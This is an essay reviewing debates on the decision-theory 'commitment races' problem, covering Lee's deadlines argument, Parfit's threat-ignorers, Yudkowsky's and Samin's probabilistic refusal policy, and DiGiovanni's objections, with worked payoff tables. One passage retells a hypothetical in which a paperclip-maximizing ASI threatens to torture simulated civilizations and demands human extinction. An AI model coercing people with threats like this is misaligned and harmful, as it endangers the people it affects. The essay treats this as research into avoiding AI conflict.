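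Agents that think alike have a reason not to race. Commenting on *The Commitment Races problem*, Wei Dai recalled an August 2009 discussion of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, under which an agent chooses as though it were also choosing for everyone who reasons as it does. Yudkowsky had argued that extra computing power could never be a disadvantage, because an agent could always use less of it. Dai recalled the reply that the agent's opponents might then decide to use less as well.

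The payoffs of Chicken can be used to show how much this could matter when an agent chooses between committing now and thinking further. Suppose that if both agents think further, they both Swerve. Let *c* be the probability that the other agent makes the same choice, whichever it is. Committing now is worth 4(1 − *c*), while thinking further is worth 3*c* + (1 − *c*) = 1 + 2*c*, so thinking is better if *c* is above 1/2. If thinking further would lead both agents only to the mixed equilibrium, worth 2 each, *c* would have to be above 0.6. If the agents are exact copies, *c* is 1 and committing now guarantees a crash.

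This is a good reason for near-copies to keep thinking, but it may not apply to agents with different designs and histories. It also won't influence an agent that follows causal decision theory, which counts only what a choice causes and ignores what it reveals about similar agents. Some agents think little because they have little computing power, and an opponent can't change that by deciding to think more. A participant in the 2009 discussion noticed that such an agent seems to gain the advantage of deciding first, as long as its opponent knows how limited it is. Yudkowsky wasn't convinced. He thought that simple games require very little computation, and that an agent too limited to model its opponent couldn't apply his theory at all.

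Dai thought the point about correlation might offer a way out of the race to think as little as possible, but he didn't want to rely on it. People would have to use this kind of reasoning to decide how long an AI should think before making any commitments, which he called "a really hairy thing to have to do". He preferred to work out how people make progress on such questions, so that an AI could learn to do the same.

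### What "unsolvable" could mean

People who doubt that the problem has a solution make claims that vary widely in strength. The most modest is that nobody has found one yet. Dai wrote that he had thought about the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and that others seemed to have got stuck in roughly the same place. Yudkowsky, who is more confident that rational agents would avoid such races, agreed that there was "some basic structural issue" he didn't know how to resolve.

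Dai also thinks there may be no simple decision rule that solves the problem. Agents might just try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or end up with a messy mixture of racing and trading. In later comments, Kokotajlo similarly suspected that every simple rule of the kind decision theorists study might do worse in realistic conditions than most people do, though he hoped he was wrong. He proposed looking beyond such rules, for example by asking how an unusually wise person with plenty of time and good tools would decide.

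Kokotajlo still expected AI systems to handle commitment races better than people do, and he noted that human societies mostly function despite people's mistakes. But he kept the problem among his top priorities because he thought the remaining risk was too high. Dai found Kokotajlo's expectation too optimistic, since AI systems that learn from people or defer to them might be no better at resisting threats than people are. Kokotajlo accepted this for systems that defer to people, but thought systems that learn from people could surpass them.

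Soto makes a stronger claim, that the trade-off between learning and holding firm is permanent. He argues that any procedure for choosing which information to use must itself either depend on that information or ignore it. He treats the failure of past attempts to escape the trade-off as only slight evidence for his claim. He thinks that even open-minded updatelessness, a proposal for commitments that leave room for later discoveries, is still subject to the trade-off, though others dispute this.

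Soto thinks greater intelligence doesn't necessarily remove the difficulty. As a Go program improves, beating a human gets easier, but beating a copy of itself does not. He thinks reaching a good agreement is more like playing the copy, because smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate but also better ways to trick one another into giving up a larger share. He allows that the ability to coordinate might grow faster, but says this would need a separate argument.

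Soto wrote that it wasn't "very likely" (above 80 per cent) that most superintelligent systems would converge on the same high degree of updatelessness, or that they could easily reach efficient agreements without falling into commitment races. He personally considered it unlikely (below 50 per cent). He gave no separate figure for each claim, but later said that efficient agreement between agents in direct contact might be one of the likelier outcomes. These figures are about how easy coordination will be, so they are compatible with disastrous conflicts being rare. Soto also thought that almost all deliberation would probably be mostly safe in practice.

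The strongest claim would be that no agent, however capable, could reliably avoid these conflicts. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) denies that there is any time pressure and rejects the idea that the problem is "deeply unsolvable", but names nobody who holds it. *Single player extensive-form games as a model of UDT* (2014), by the LessWrong writer cousin_it, used single-player games to represent the problems that updateless decision theory handles well. Commenting on Soto's post ten years later, cousin_it wrote that what people want from decision theory is "fundamentally unachievable" except in very simple situations, because multiplayer games can't be reduced to single-player ones.

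That comes close to a claim of impossibility, but it concerns a general theory of how to decide. A commenter on Demski's post had similarly argued that multiplayer games have no best player. In Chicken, for example, the right plan depends on the opponents. An agent may still find a plan that works well against those it is likely to meet. Soto agreed with cousin_it that the obstacle was fundamental, but thought practical measures might conceivably reduce the problem to "near-nothingness".

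## The reply that there are only two deadlines

Knight Lee posted *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* on LessWrong on 12 April 2025. "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. Lee accepts that an agent gains by committing before it learns what others have committed to, and that two agents who both do this can ruin each other. But Lee denies that this leaves them too little time to think.

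On this view an agent faces only two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other agents to read and verify their commitments. It must also commit before its own reasoning has used so much computing power that the others can no longer simulate it. Lee thought neither deadline was close enough to make a rational agent rush. Four days later, after an exchange in the comments, Lee wrote that commitment races might still be a serious problem.

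The post is about acausal trade. LessWrong's article *Acausal Trade* defines this as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, even if they cannot communicate and have no direct evidence that the other exists. Lee imagines a friendly ASI on one side of the universe and a hostile one on the other. One ASI simulates the other to check that the other's offer is honest. The second then runs a simulation to check that the first has accepted.

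A commenter asked why an ASI would bargain for part of a pie when it could take whatever it wanted. Lee agreed that an ASI wouldn't bargain with humanity, which it could ignore as people ignore ants. Commitment races arise between agents that each control something the other cares about.

### A threat from inside a simulation

Lee introduces the problem with a story set in 2050. People living in comfort with the help of a friendly ASI ask it to simulate other ways history could have gone. In half of the simulations, an ASI that cares only about paperclips takes over the Earth. When researchers study this ASI, they find that it is talking to them. It knows that some civilizations will simulate it, and it warns that it will one day simulate them in return and torture them if they aren't making enough paperclips.

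Shutting down the simulation doesn't help, because something similar probably exists elsewhere and will carry out the same threat. The researchers check the ASI's code, find that it isn't bluffing, and give in. The ASI also demands that humanity die out. It has worked out that this makes people more likely to agree to make paperclips, because doing so without going extinct then looks like a compromise.

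In Lee's view, the people lost because they looked at the ASI before binding themselves. They should first have made themselves unable to give in to any threat and committed to answering any harm with half as much harm. The ASI would have discovered this when it simulated them. Threatening them would then have left it with fewer paperclips, so it would have threatened only civilizations that could still give in.

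This protects the people only if the ASI hasn't bound itself in the same way. If it has, both sides carry out their threats. Lee therefore needed to explain how agents could commit without looking and still make compatible commitments.

### Why the deadlines may be far away

Kokotajlo argued that agents are under constant pressure to commit because others are observing their thoughts. Lee doesn't spell out why being observed should be harmless, but the deadlines suggest a reason. Someone simulating an agent can run the simulation forward until the agent commits. If the agent thinks for a thousand years and then binds itself to refuse threats, the simulation will show the refusal just as it would if the agent had committed on the first day. The extra thought does no harm unless it takes too much computation to simulate. Lee expects this only after a "ridiculous amount" of computation, when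 even a galaxy-sized computer would be too small to follow the agent's reasoning.

The agent also decides when to read the others' commitments. Until then it has nothing to yield to, like a driver in Chicken who wears a blindfold until she has made up her mind. It can study bargaining in general for as long as it likes and choose its own commitment before reading theirs.

A commenter on *The Commitment Races problem* had proposed the same order of work years earlier. The commenter suggested that the first rule of acausal trade was to build an enormously powerful mind and have it think very carefully before simulating anyone. Kokotajlo replied that this was plausibly a good rule, but that AI systems wouldn't automatically follow it. He added that thinking about acausal trade is, in a sense, already taking part in it.

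Both of Kokotajlo's answers apply to Lee's argument. An ASI might easily see that it should wait, but Kokotajlo worries about what an AI will do before it becomes that capable. And if thinking about trade is itself a form of trade, an agent can't be sure that it hasn't already passed the deadline for reading others.

The same commenter also saw a problem with the other deadline. A trading partner might simulate an agent for only 100 steps and never learn of a better idea the agent would have had on step 101. The agent's time to think therefore depends on how much computing power others choose to use for the simulation, which may be far less than they could use.

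To answer Kokotajlo, Lee has to show that an agent can think for a long time without learning or working out what its rivals have committed to. Showing that no commitment is due by a particular date would not be enough, because Kokotajlo's argument doesn't depend on clock time.

This is easier to believe of agents on opposite sides of the universe than of AI systems on the same planet. A distant ASI can't force anyone to simulate it, but a nearby rival can announce that it has bound itself to demand 90 per cent, and the other system then knows about the commitment whether or not it was ready to.

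Lee has since described a kind of acausal trade with a different deadline. In a proposal by David Matolcsi, people who manage to keep control of AI would later reward simulated AIs for sparing humanity. An ASI that had taken over the real world might then spare people too, in case it was in one of the simulations. Lee thinks such a deal benefits from commitment now, because it may become impossible once people learn how often civilizations succeed in aligning their AI, though Lee qualifies this with a "maybe". Similarly, two farmers who want to insure each other against hail have to agree before they know whose crops it hit. If this is right, learning a fact about the world can make a bargain impossible even when the agent has read nobody's commitment, so there are more than two deadlines.

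### Agents that behave like rocks

Many thought experiments about commitment races include an agent so simple that others can tell what it will do just by thinking about it. Lee compares such an agent to a rock with an ultimatum. Nobody can negotiate with it, so others must give it what it demands or go without a deal. If such agents do well, other agents have a reason to become like them quickly, before thinking about anyone else.

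Lee argues that rocks have no power in real acausal trades. Some are just stupid, like actual rocks. The article *Acausal Trade* supports this part of the argument, since it says that trade works only between agents smart enough to predict each other and close enough in power for the weaker to offer something worthwhile. Other rocks were built by more intelligent beings that had already made their own commitments, so the trade is really with the builders. A civilization that wants 90 per cent of a pie gains nothing by building a simple machine to demand it, because the others will treat the demand as the civilization's own.

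In the comments, Lee added that becoming a rock helps an agent only if the others know about it before they decide what kind of rock to become themselves. But any being with real power is the product of a complicated process such as evolution. To learn its commitment, others would have to simulate both the being and that process, and they can easily refuse to do that until they have committed. Every agent must then choose its ultimatum without knowing the others' ultimatums, so it does best to choose one that is compatible with theirs, such as taking half.

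This overlooks an AI that binds itself while it is still simple and becomes powerful later, which is the case that worried Kokotajlo. Such an AI is no longer stupid by the time its commitment matters, and nothing more intelligent chose its demand for it. Its early commitment may also be easy to guess, because another ASI might only need to work out what a crude bargaining program would be likely to demand, without simulating the history of life on a distant planet.

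### Dividing a pie

Lee compares committing without looking to a game of Chicken with an extra option. Besides going straight or getting completely out of the way, each driver can swerve just far enough to miss someone who swerves equally far. Drivers who both swerve too far waste a little road, but if both swerve too little, they scrape each other, which is much better than a head-on crash as long as the commitments keep the damage in proportion.

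In Lee's example, two sides divide a pie, and each commits to a share before seeing the other's choice. If each asks for 49 per cent, both get what they asked for. If each asks for 51 per cent, they can't both have it, and their commitments require each side to destroy whatever the other takes above 49 per cent. Each side then destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51.

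Suppose both start with 50 per cent. Each destroys 1 point of the other's share, leaving 49 each. That is 2 points short of 51, so each destroys 1 more point, leaving 48. Now they are 3 points short, so each raises its extra destruction from 1 point to 1.5, leaving 47.5. The shares then fall to 47.25, 47.125, and so on towards 47. They can also go straight to 47 each, so the dispute destroys 6 per cent of the pie.

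Lee works out only this case. The following derivation isn't in the post, but it extends the same rule to any two demands that overlap. Let A demand *a* per cent and B demand *b* per cent, and let *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> be what they end up with. A allows B whatever A's demand leaves over, minus half of A's own shortfall, and B treats A the same way:

*x*<sub>B</sub> = (100 − *a*) − ½(*a* − *x*<sub>A</sub>)

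*x*<sub>A</sub> = (100 − *b*) − ½(*b* − *x*<sub>B</sub>)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives ¾*x*<sub>A</sub> = 150 − 1½*b* − ¾*a*, and therefore

*x*<sub>A</sub> = 200 − 2*b* − *a*.

B's share is 200 − 2*a* − *b*. The formulas hold as long as neither share falls below zero. Each side gets its own demand minus twice the overlap, so every point of overlap destroys three points of pie.

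| A demands | B demands | A gets | B gets | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 51 | 51 | 47 | 47 | 6 |
| 55 | 50 | 45 | 40 | 15 |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 66⅔ | 66⅔ | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Once the demands overlap, each extra point that one side demands reduces its own share by one point and the other side's by two. Small misjudgements do limited damage, but the losses grow quickly. If both sides ask for 60 per cent, more than half of the pie is lost, and if both ask for two-thirds, nothing is left.

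Lee stresses that each side must punish the other for punishing it, "at least a little". Suppose A demands 70 per cent and B demands 51. If they destroyed only the excess, A would be left with 49 per cent, the same as if it had asked for 49. A would lose nothing by demanding 70, and would gain if B turned out to be timid and asked for only 30. With the extra punishment, A gets 28 per cent and B gets 9, so A has a good reason not to demand 70.

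The rate can be higher or lower than half a point. If each side destroys *k* points for every point of its shortfall, with *k* below 1, a side that demands an extra point loses *k*/(1 − *k*) points and the other side loses 1/(1 − *k*). With *k* at 0.1, a side that overreaches by a point loses only about 0.11 points, and two demands of 51 per cent leave each side with 48.8. With *k* at 0.9, it loses 9 points, and the same demands leave each side with 31. Mild punishment wastes less when agents make honest mistakes, but it also penalises greed less.

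The punishment has to be binding, because neither side will want to carry it out. In the case of two 51 per cent demands, if A carries out the extra punishment and B doesn't, A gets 49 per cent and B gets 48, rather than the 47 B would have got by punishing too. Like Schelling's threats, the rule helps the agent that adopts it only if the agent can't abandon it later.

Lee also provides for demands that leave some of the pie unclaimed. If one side asks for 10 points less than the other has left for it, each side has a backup commitment to take 4.9 of those points, so they waste almost nothing. This makes modest demands safer, but it is still worth risking some overlap. An agent that raises its demand by one point gains about half a point if there is a gap and loses one point if there is an overlap. If it is unsure what the other will ask for, it does best to raise its demand until the chance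 of an overlap is about one in three, so even careful agents would sometimes clash.

The rule doesn't determine who should get what, because any two demands that add up to 100 per cent are stable. Suppose A demands 90 per cent and B demands 10. If B asks for 11 instead, it ends up with 9, and if it asks for 9, it ends up with about 9.5. B does best to stay at 10, however unfair that is. The same is true if B learns of A's demand before making its own. The pie rule makes a clash less damaging but doesn't remove the advantage of committing first, so Lee still needs both sides to choose without knowing the other's demand.

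Lee expects superintelligent agents to choose compatible demands because each will understand its own biases and the other's, and will "find the middle between everything". But an agent can't allow for another's biases without knowing fairly well how the other thinks, and it is supposed to avoid learning that until it has committed. Two strangers dividing a pie might both pick the obvious midpoint, but there is no obvious midpoint for Kokotajlo's two AIs, one using the Nash solution and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

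### Lee's doubts and the commenter's answer

On 13 April, the day after publishing the post, Lee added that the solution might not work, because it requires that both sides can think clearly about what to commit to without "accidentally" imagining each other so accurately that one can threaten the other. An agent wise enough to foresee this could resolve to ignore whatever it imagined by accident, but some agents may not be that wise. Lee still gave the solution a 75 per cent chance of working.

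This doubt should be taken seriously, because *Acausal Trade* lists several ways agents might predict one another, and only some involve simulation. It can be enough to know that the other agent is a powerful optimizer, has a certain goal and can use resources. An ASI that studies how powerful optimizers bargain therefore learns something about its rivals' commitments without reading any of them. Soto made much the same point about guesswork and general reasoning in 2024. The deadline for reading others may arrive gradually, while the agent believes it is still only doing theory.

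A commenter on the post defended the conclusion that races can be avoided, but for a different reason. Lee had described the race theory as the claim that whoever commits second must accept a bad deal to get anything. The commenter objected that this is true only of agents that follow causal decision theory. Other agents can refuse an unfair offer, even if that leaves them with nothing, because a policy of refusing makes unfair offers less common.

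The ultimatum game shows how this could leave someone better off. Suppose every proposer will demand $9 of the $10 from a responder who accepts such demands, so she gets $1 each time. If she refuses them, some proposers foresee it and ask for only $5, while the rest demand $9 anyway and she gets nothing. Her average is then $5 times the fraction who foresee the refusal, so she does better by refusing if more than one in five foresee it.

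Lee replied that believers in the race theory would say that punishing a rock is useless, so an opponent who can become like one still wins. The commenter answered that the responder's real opponent is the agent that decided to be unfair and turned itself into a rock, and that the refusal punishes that decision whether or not the rock can still make choices.

An unfair agent might try to escape punishment by hiding where its rock came from. The commenter thought this would be self-defeating. If concealment worked, more agents would try it, until most of the rocks issuing ultimatums had once been unfair agents. Responders would then suspect and refuse them all. Predictions about how people behave likewise become less accurate as others exploit them, because people adapt.

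This answer depends on how many rocks are tricks created by unfair agents. A responder who refuses every rock also loses whatever she could have got from the ones that aren't tricks. If these are common, she loses a lot by refusing and deters few of the agents she meets.

### The exception for innocent rocks

The exchange led Lee to a more serious problem on 16 April. Suppose an agent has committed to take half of the pie and punish anyone who asks for more. It could add an exception for rocks that committed without foreseeing that exception, whether through simulating the agent or through some other acausal influence. If it met such a rock demanding 90 per cent, it would give in and take 10. If both followed the pie rule instead, the agent would get nothing and the rock 25.

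The exception seems to have no downside for the agent. It doesn't encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes every rock that was influenced by it. Lee saw no reason in the original argument for an agent not to add it. But if agents add it, the best thing to be is a rock that doesn't know rocks win. The advantage then goes to whoever commits with the least understanding of everyone else, and the commitment race may return.

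It returns in an unusual form. An agent that hurries to become a rock in order to benefit from the exception doesn't qualify for it, so the exception gives no reason to hurry to anyone who understands it. The agents that benefit are those that were hasty for some other reason, such as a crude design or training that favoured stubbornness. A thoughtful ASI could therefore avoid racing and still give up most of the pie to less thoughtful ones.

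Agents would also have to tell innocent rocks from calculating ones by finding out why each rock committed when it did. A calculating agent would try to look innocent, and the commenter's argument about hidden origins would then apply. Responders who couldn't tell them apart would have to refuse both or yield to both, and yielding to both would give thoughtful agents a reason to race after all.

Lee concluded that the commenter might have a better explanation of why races end fairly, though Lee was now less certain that they do. For refusals to deter a simple agent, they have to influence it even though it can't simulate the more complex mind that would refuse. Lee at first thought this was impossible. But a complex mind's decisions may be made up of simpler algorithms, and the simple agent might be able to imagine some of those. For example, a proposer can guess that an ASI will turn down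 an insulting offer without reproducing its every thought.

Lee and the commenter rely on opposite assumptions about acausal influence. Lee's deadlines are easy to meet if agents influence one another only through deliberate simulation, because an agent can put that off until it is ready. The commenter's refusals work if influence also passes through simple reasoning that almost any agent could do. But then an agent that is still deliberating is also exposed to influence, and can't stay safe just by refusing to run simulations. Using both defences would require simple agents to foresee a refusal while advanced agents avoid foreseeing a demand. This could be true, since a general disposition to refuse may be easier to predict than a particular demand, but neither Lee nor the commenter argues for it.

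The outcome affects Lee's recommendation that AI developers steer an ASI towards acausal trade, so that even a misaligned one wouldn't create great amounts of suffering. The ASI might find friendly trading partners from luckier planets, perhaps one with a single island nation and no AI arms race, or one where a tenth of the population worries about AI risk. But Lee also wrote that whether such trade is good or dangerous depends on whether commitment races are a threat. That question is open again, which makes the recommendation much harder to defend.

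After 16 April, Lee still thought the proposal might work, but for a narrower reason. If both sides race to commit and their demands overlap slightly, proportionate punishment can prevent a disaster. For example, if one of Kokotajlo's two AIs thought it deserved 55 per cent of a pie and the other thought it deserved 50, they would lose 15 per cent of the pie instead of fighting an all-out war.

But both sides would need to have adopted a mild enough rule before they met. Suppose one side destroys half a point for each point of its shortfall, as Lee suggests, while the other destroys two. Each round of punishment then provokes another just as large. If they demand 51 and 50 per cent, an overlap of only one point, the milder side ends up with nothing and the harsher side with about a quarter of the pie.

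## The reply that rational agents refuse those who commit first

An agent that commits first gains only if the other side gives way. If the other side will refuse, the agent has no reason to race and loses nothing by thinking longer. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind, as did the commenter who told Lee that refusing unfair offers makes them rarer. On this view, it hardly matters how close the deadlines are.

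### Parfit's threat-ignorers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguished threats from warnings. Someone who says he will do something unless he gets his way is giving a warning if doing it would be worse only for the listener, and making a threat if it would be worse for both. A bank that says it will repossess a house unless the owner pays the mortgage is giving a warning, because it would rather take the house than let the debt go. Ignoring the bank is foolish, since it will act in its own interest whatever the owner is like. Someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out, and makes it only because he expects it to work.

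In Parfit's desert island example, a man keeps a slave by threatening to set off a bomb. The slave can free himself by becoming a threat-ignorer, because the bomber can see that another threat would gain him nothing and that he would have to blow himself up. Killing the bomber wouldn't work, because the bomb explodes unless he regularly dials a secret number. Parfit concluded that if everyone could see everyone else's dispositions, it would probably be better for each person to become a "trustworthy threat-ignorer", who also keeps promises.

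The escape works only because the bomber had, as Parfit remarks, foolishly not threatened to ignore such a change in the slave. If the bomber had committed beforehand to setting off the bomb if the slave stopped working for any reason, the slave's new disposition would have killed them both. Refusal protects the slave because the bomber can still decide whether to threaten him again.

Parfit thought it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it. When the bomber demands the coconut, the other man knows that refusing will kill him and benefit nobody.

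The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. To show that keeping a costly promise can be rational, he argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for the agent to have. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replied with the case of a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber can't frighten him into opening his safe. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. His insanity is useful to him, so on Gauthier's view burning the manuscripts is rational too.

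Gauthier originally accepted that the slave on the island should refuse to hand over the coconut and die. He later said that people needn't stick to a disposition once it has clearly failed to make their lives go better. This makes threats harder to deter. If the slave will drop his disposition just before it kills him, a bomber who can see this has every reason to demand the coconut. To deter the bomber, the slave must be willing to refuse even when refusing is disastrous, whether or not that is rational. But then both men can die if the bomber forgets this and makes his threat.

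### Refusing just often enough

In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky proposed a policy of sometimes accepting unfair demands. If an opponent in the ultimatum game demanded $6 of the $10 and Yudkowsky thought $5 was fair, he would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The opponent would average slightly less than $5, and so would have done better to ask for $5.

The same rule works for any demand of *d* dollars above 5. The responder accepts with probability 5/*d* minus a small margin. Ignoring the margin, the proposer expects *d* × 5/*d* = 5 dollars, and the responder expects (10 − *d*) × 5/*d* = 50/*d* − 5 dollars.

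| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $7 | 71% | $5.00 | $2.14 | $2.86 |
| $8 | 63% | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

Because of the margin, the proposer averages just under $5 on any demand above $5. Against an opponent who insists on $6, this policy earns the responder about $3.33, whereas always refusing such demands would earn her nothing.

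Yudkowsky wrote that he wouldn't be "locked into warfare" with someone who demanded $6. His policy would greatly reduce the damage from conflict between Kokotajlo's two AIs, which have different standards of fairness. In the earlier illustration, suppose A follows this policy and B demands its Nash share of 0.667, leaving 0.577 for A. A thinks B deserves 0.618, so it accepts with a probability just under 0.618/0.667, or about 93 per cent. B then averages about 0.618 and A about 0.535. They have about a 7 per cent chance of failing to agree, instead of being certain to go to war.

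Mikhail Samin, in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, extends the policy to other games. He takes it from a story by Yudkowsky in which children divide 12 sweets and sometimes roll dice to decide whether to accept an offer. A child whose offer is rejected knows that nobody is punishing her, because the other child may honestly have a different idea of what is fair.

In Samin's version of Chicken, each driver gets −100 if both Dare and crash. If only one Dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets −1, and both get 0 if both Swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who Swerves gives each driver 2 on average, which Samin treats as the fair result. If the other driver has committed to Dare, Samin's agent Swerves 97 per cent of the time. The committed driver then expects 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the 2 from the coin toss. The agent expects about −4, which is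 better than the −100 it would get by always Daring.

An agent has to refuse more often when a crash does less harm. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, an agent facing a driver committed to Dare would have to Dare slightly more than a quarter of the time. At exactly a quarter, the committed driver would average 4 × 3/4 = 3, the same as the payoff when both Swerve.

Samin has in mind agents that follow logical decision theory, a family of theories that includes updateless decision theory. He argues, much as Yudkowsky did to Soto, that such an agent can read a commitment and still respond as its policy requires, so it makes no difference whether the agent reads it before or after deciding.

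The policy also requires some idea of what the other side stands to gain, and Samin advises an agent with no idea to refuse outright. When a commenter objected that a driver should obviously swerve to avoid a boulder, Samin made an exception for natural dangers. This exception raises Lee's problem of telling natural dangers from those that result from strategic calculation.

Repeated offers make the policy harder to apply. Suppose a proposer first demands $9 and offers an even split if the responder refuses. If she accepts the first demand half the time and the even split whenever it is offered, he averages $7 and she averages $3. One suggestion under Samin's post was to reject every opening demand, explain the policy, and apply it only to a final offer. But people sometimes improve their offers for good reasons, such as learning that their alternatives are worse than they thought. The commenter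 who raised the problem saw no way to allow for this without inviting exploitation.

Another commenter asked whether anyone could derive Samin's results mathematically from a precise version of logical decision theory. Someone replied that Yudkowsky had called this an open problem about a year earlier. Dai also said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general theory. The arithmetic shows that the policy makes unfair demands unprofitable in simple games, but not that every rational agent would adopt it.

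### When the other side also refuses

An agent can use this policy to enforce any standard of fairness, including one that others think unfair. Soto raised this with Yudkowsky in the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), arguing that the other side can in turn punish an agent for its notion of fairness.

Suppose Alice thinks $5 each is fair, while Bob thinks he should get $6 and she should get $4. If Bob demands $6, Alice accepts about five times in six, so he averages $5 and she averages $3.33. If Alice demands $5, Bob accepts about four times in five, and each averages $4. Bob might then threaten to accept her demand only half the time unless she stops refusing his. Alice could threaten to refuse even more often unless he withdraws that threat, and so on.

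Yudkowsky answered that capable agents won't compete in levels of sophistication. This is plausible when both sides are equally capable and know it, because each can see that the other could match any further move. But they also have to stop at compatible demands, and Alice could stop at an even split while Bob stops at 60 per cent. Soto wrote that he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent systems would converge on notions of fairness that let them coordinate.

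Agents could try to converge by adjusting their standards when others keep refusing their offers. But an agent that does this may be open to exploitation again, since others could refuse on purpose. Samin thinks an agent dealing with true aliens probably shouldn't adjust, and certainly not towards an unequal standard. A commenter worried that in bargaining more complicated than dividing a sum of money, the policy without any adjustment could be almost as wasteful as never giving in.

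Yudkowsky also said that he invented timeless decision theory because he doubted that two perfectly rational agents would have to betray each other in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. He recommended being just as sceptical of the idea that whoever commits first gets $9 and leaves the other with $1.

Anthony DiGiovanni is a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which works on preventing conflict between AI systems. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), DiGiovanni warns against treating the two problems alike. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal and only need a way to reach it. In Chicken and the ultimatum game, the players prefer different agreements, so even if they can make any agreement they like, they still have to decide which one.

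### Agents that expected a softer opponent

DiGiovanni's "Fair Policy" is to commit to a fair demand and refuse unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. This can deter an opponent that learns of the policy, or predicts it, before choosing a demand, but not one that has already committed because it expected others to be softer. An agent with the Fair Policy avoids exploitation by not letting the other side's commitment determine its own, and DiGiovanni sees no reason to be confident that the other side won't do the same.

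Such an opponent isn't necessarily stupid, because a commitment that turns out badly ex post can be reasonable ex ante. Suppose Bob must commit to demanding either $5 or $9 before he knows whom he will face. A fraction *s* of responders accept any demand. The rest follow Yudkowsky's policy with a margin of one percentage point, so they accept a demand for $9 about 54.6 per cent of the time. Demanding $9 earns Bob $9 from a soft responder and about $4.91 on average from a refuser. It is better than demanding $5 if

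9*s* + 4.91(1 − *s*) > 5,

which means that *s* is above about 0.022. A single soft responder in 45 is enough to make the demand worthwhile.

A responder who always refuses demands above $5 is a much stronger deterrent. If all the refusers did this, Bob would gain from demanding $9 only if 9*s* > 5, which means more than five in nine responders would have to be soft. But these refusers would get nothing when he demanded $9 anyway. They could compromise by accepting a $9 demand a third of the time, and Bob would then gain from making it only if more than one in three responders were soft.

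The refuser also bears most of the cost of the gentler policy. If Bob commits to $9 and meets Alice, who follows the policy, he averages only 9 cents less than if he had asked for $5, while Alice averages about $0.55 instead of $5.

Bob could avoid this mistake by finding out Alice's policy first, but DiGiovanni explains in *Taboo “equilibrium”* why Bob might prefer not to. Suppose they bargain through computer programs and Bob can read Alice's before committing to his own. Her program may demand more if he reads it first, because this suggests that he plans to adapt to what he finds. He would then avoid incompatible demands but get a worse deal. He has the same problem if he writes a program that lowers its demand whenever the two demands are incompatible, because Alice's program could demand more from programs that do this.

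The Fair Policy would still work if nearly all capable agents adopted it, perhaps because each reasoned that similar agents would make the same choice. DiGiovanni doubts that agents can count on others to do so. Agents that share a decision theory may still understand the situation differently or pay attention to different evidence about one another. Past behaviour may not help them much in predicting one another either, if the stakes were lower then or someone could enforce agreements.

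A commenter on DiGiovanni's 2023 post suggested that an agent might read its opponent's source code and see that a high demand would fail. DiGiovanni replied that an agent committed to a high demand could use the same reasoning, hoping that its opponent would read its code and see that refusing would fail. Under Samin's post, a CLR researcher argued similarly that threateners and their targets have the same incentive to choose a policy that doesn't depend on the other's. The researcher added that cooperation among potential targets might work against threats, but that other factors might favour threats.

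Samin and DiGiovanni discussed the problem in the comments on DiGiovanni's *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), which promotes changes in how agents bargain that leave all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. Samin expected smart agents that follow logical decision theory to solve the problem easily, without needing the details of bargaining, and cited his earlier post. DiGiovanni replied that the post explains why it is irrational to threaten an agent after learning that it has this policy, but doesn't address an agent that had already committed because it expected a different policy.

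DiGiovanni's objection shows that a sensible agent might still commit first, but it doesn't show that this would be common. In his 2023 post, he says that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He doesn't expect aggressive demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents would accept fair ones. He worries about agents whose beliefs or preferences are extreme enough to make aggressive demands seem worth the risk.

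### How many agents have to refuse

If nearly all agents refuse unfair demands and expect others to do the same, the time pressure disappears, because committing early to demand $9 brings in slightly less than asking for $5. Kokotajlo agrees that an agent has much less reason to bully others if it expects many of them to resist. Bullying would then waste resources and start fights, and others might join forces against the bully.

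Kokotajlo's definition of a consequentialist excludes agents that refuse in this way, and he expects truly rational agents to handle commitment races well. But he isn't confident that the AI systems people build will be truly rational. He points out that experts asked today for a theory of rationality would probably suggest something like causal decision theory or Nash equilibrium, and agents that follow either would often give in.

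Agents' beliefs about one another matter as much as how they would actually behave. Even if every agent followed Yudkowsky's policy, an agent that wrongly thought a tenth of the others were soft would still expect to gain from committing to demand $9. It might need to think longer to discover its mistake, but the apparent advantage of committing early would discourage it from taking that time.

If only some agents refuse, an agent that expects to meet enough non-refusers still has a reason to commit early. Refusers may also need to act early, because their policy can deter only opponents who know about it before committing. In reply to a commenter who thought competition would favour agents that follow logical decision theory, DiGiovanni says that an agent benefits from its policy when others observe it and change their behaviour. If nobody knows that an agent will refuse, it only loses a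 deal by refusing.

A refuser therefore has a reason to make its policy known early. It could commit to refusing unfair demands before deciding exactly what is fair, but the less it has decided, the harder it is for others to know which demands it will refuse.

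## Commitments that leave room for later thought

An agent that hasn't yet worked out what is fair can still commit early to a way of working it out, or to a way of limiting the damage if its demand clashes with someone else's. People who propose such designs accept that agents are under pressure to commit before they have thought enough, and try to make early commitments harmless.

### Conditional commitments

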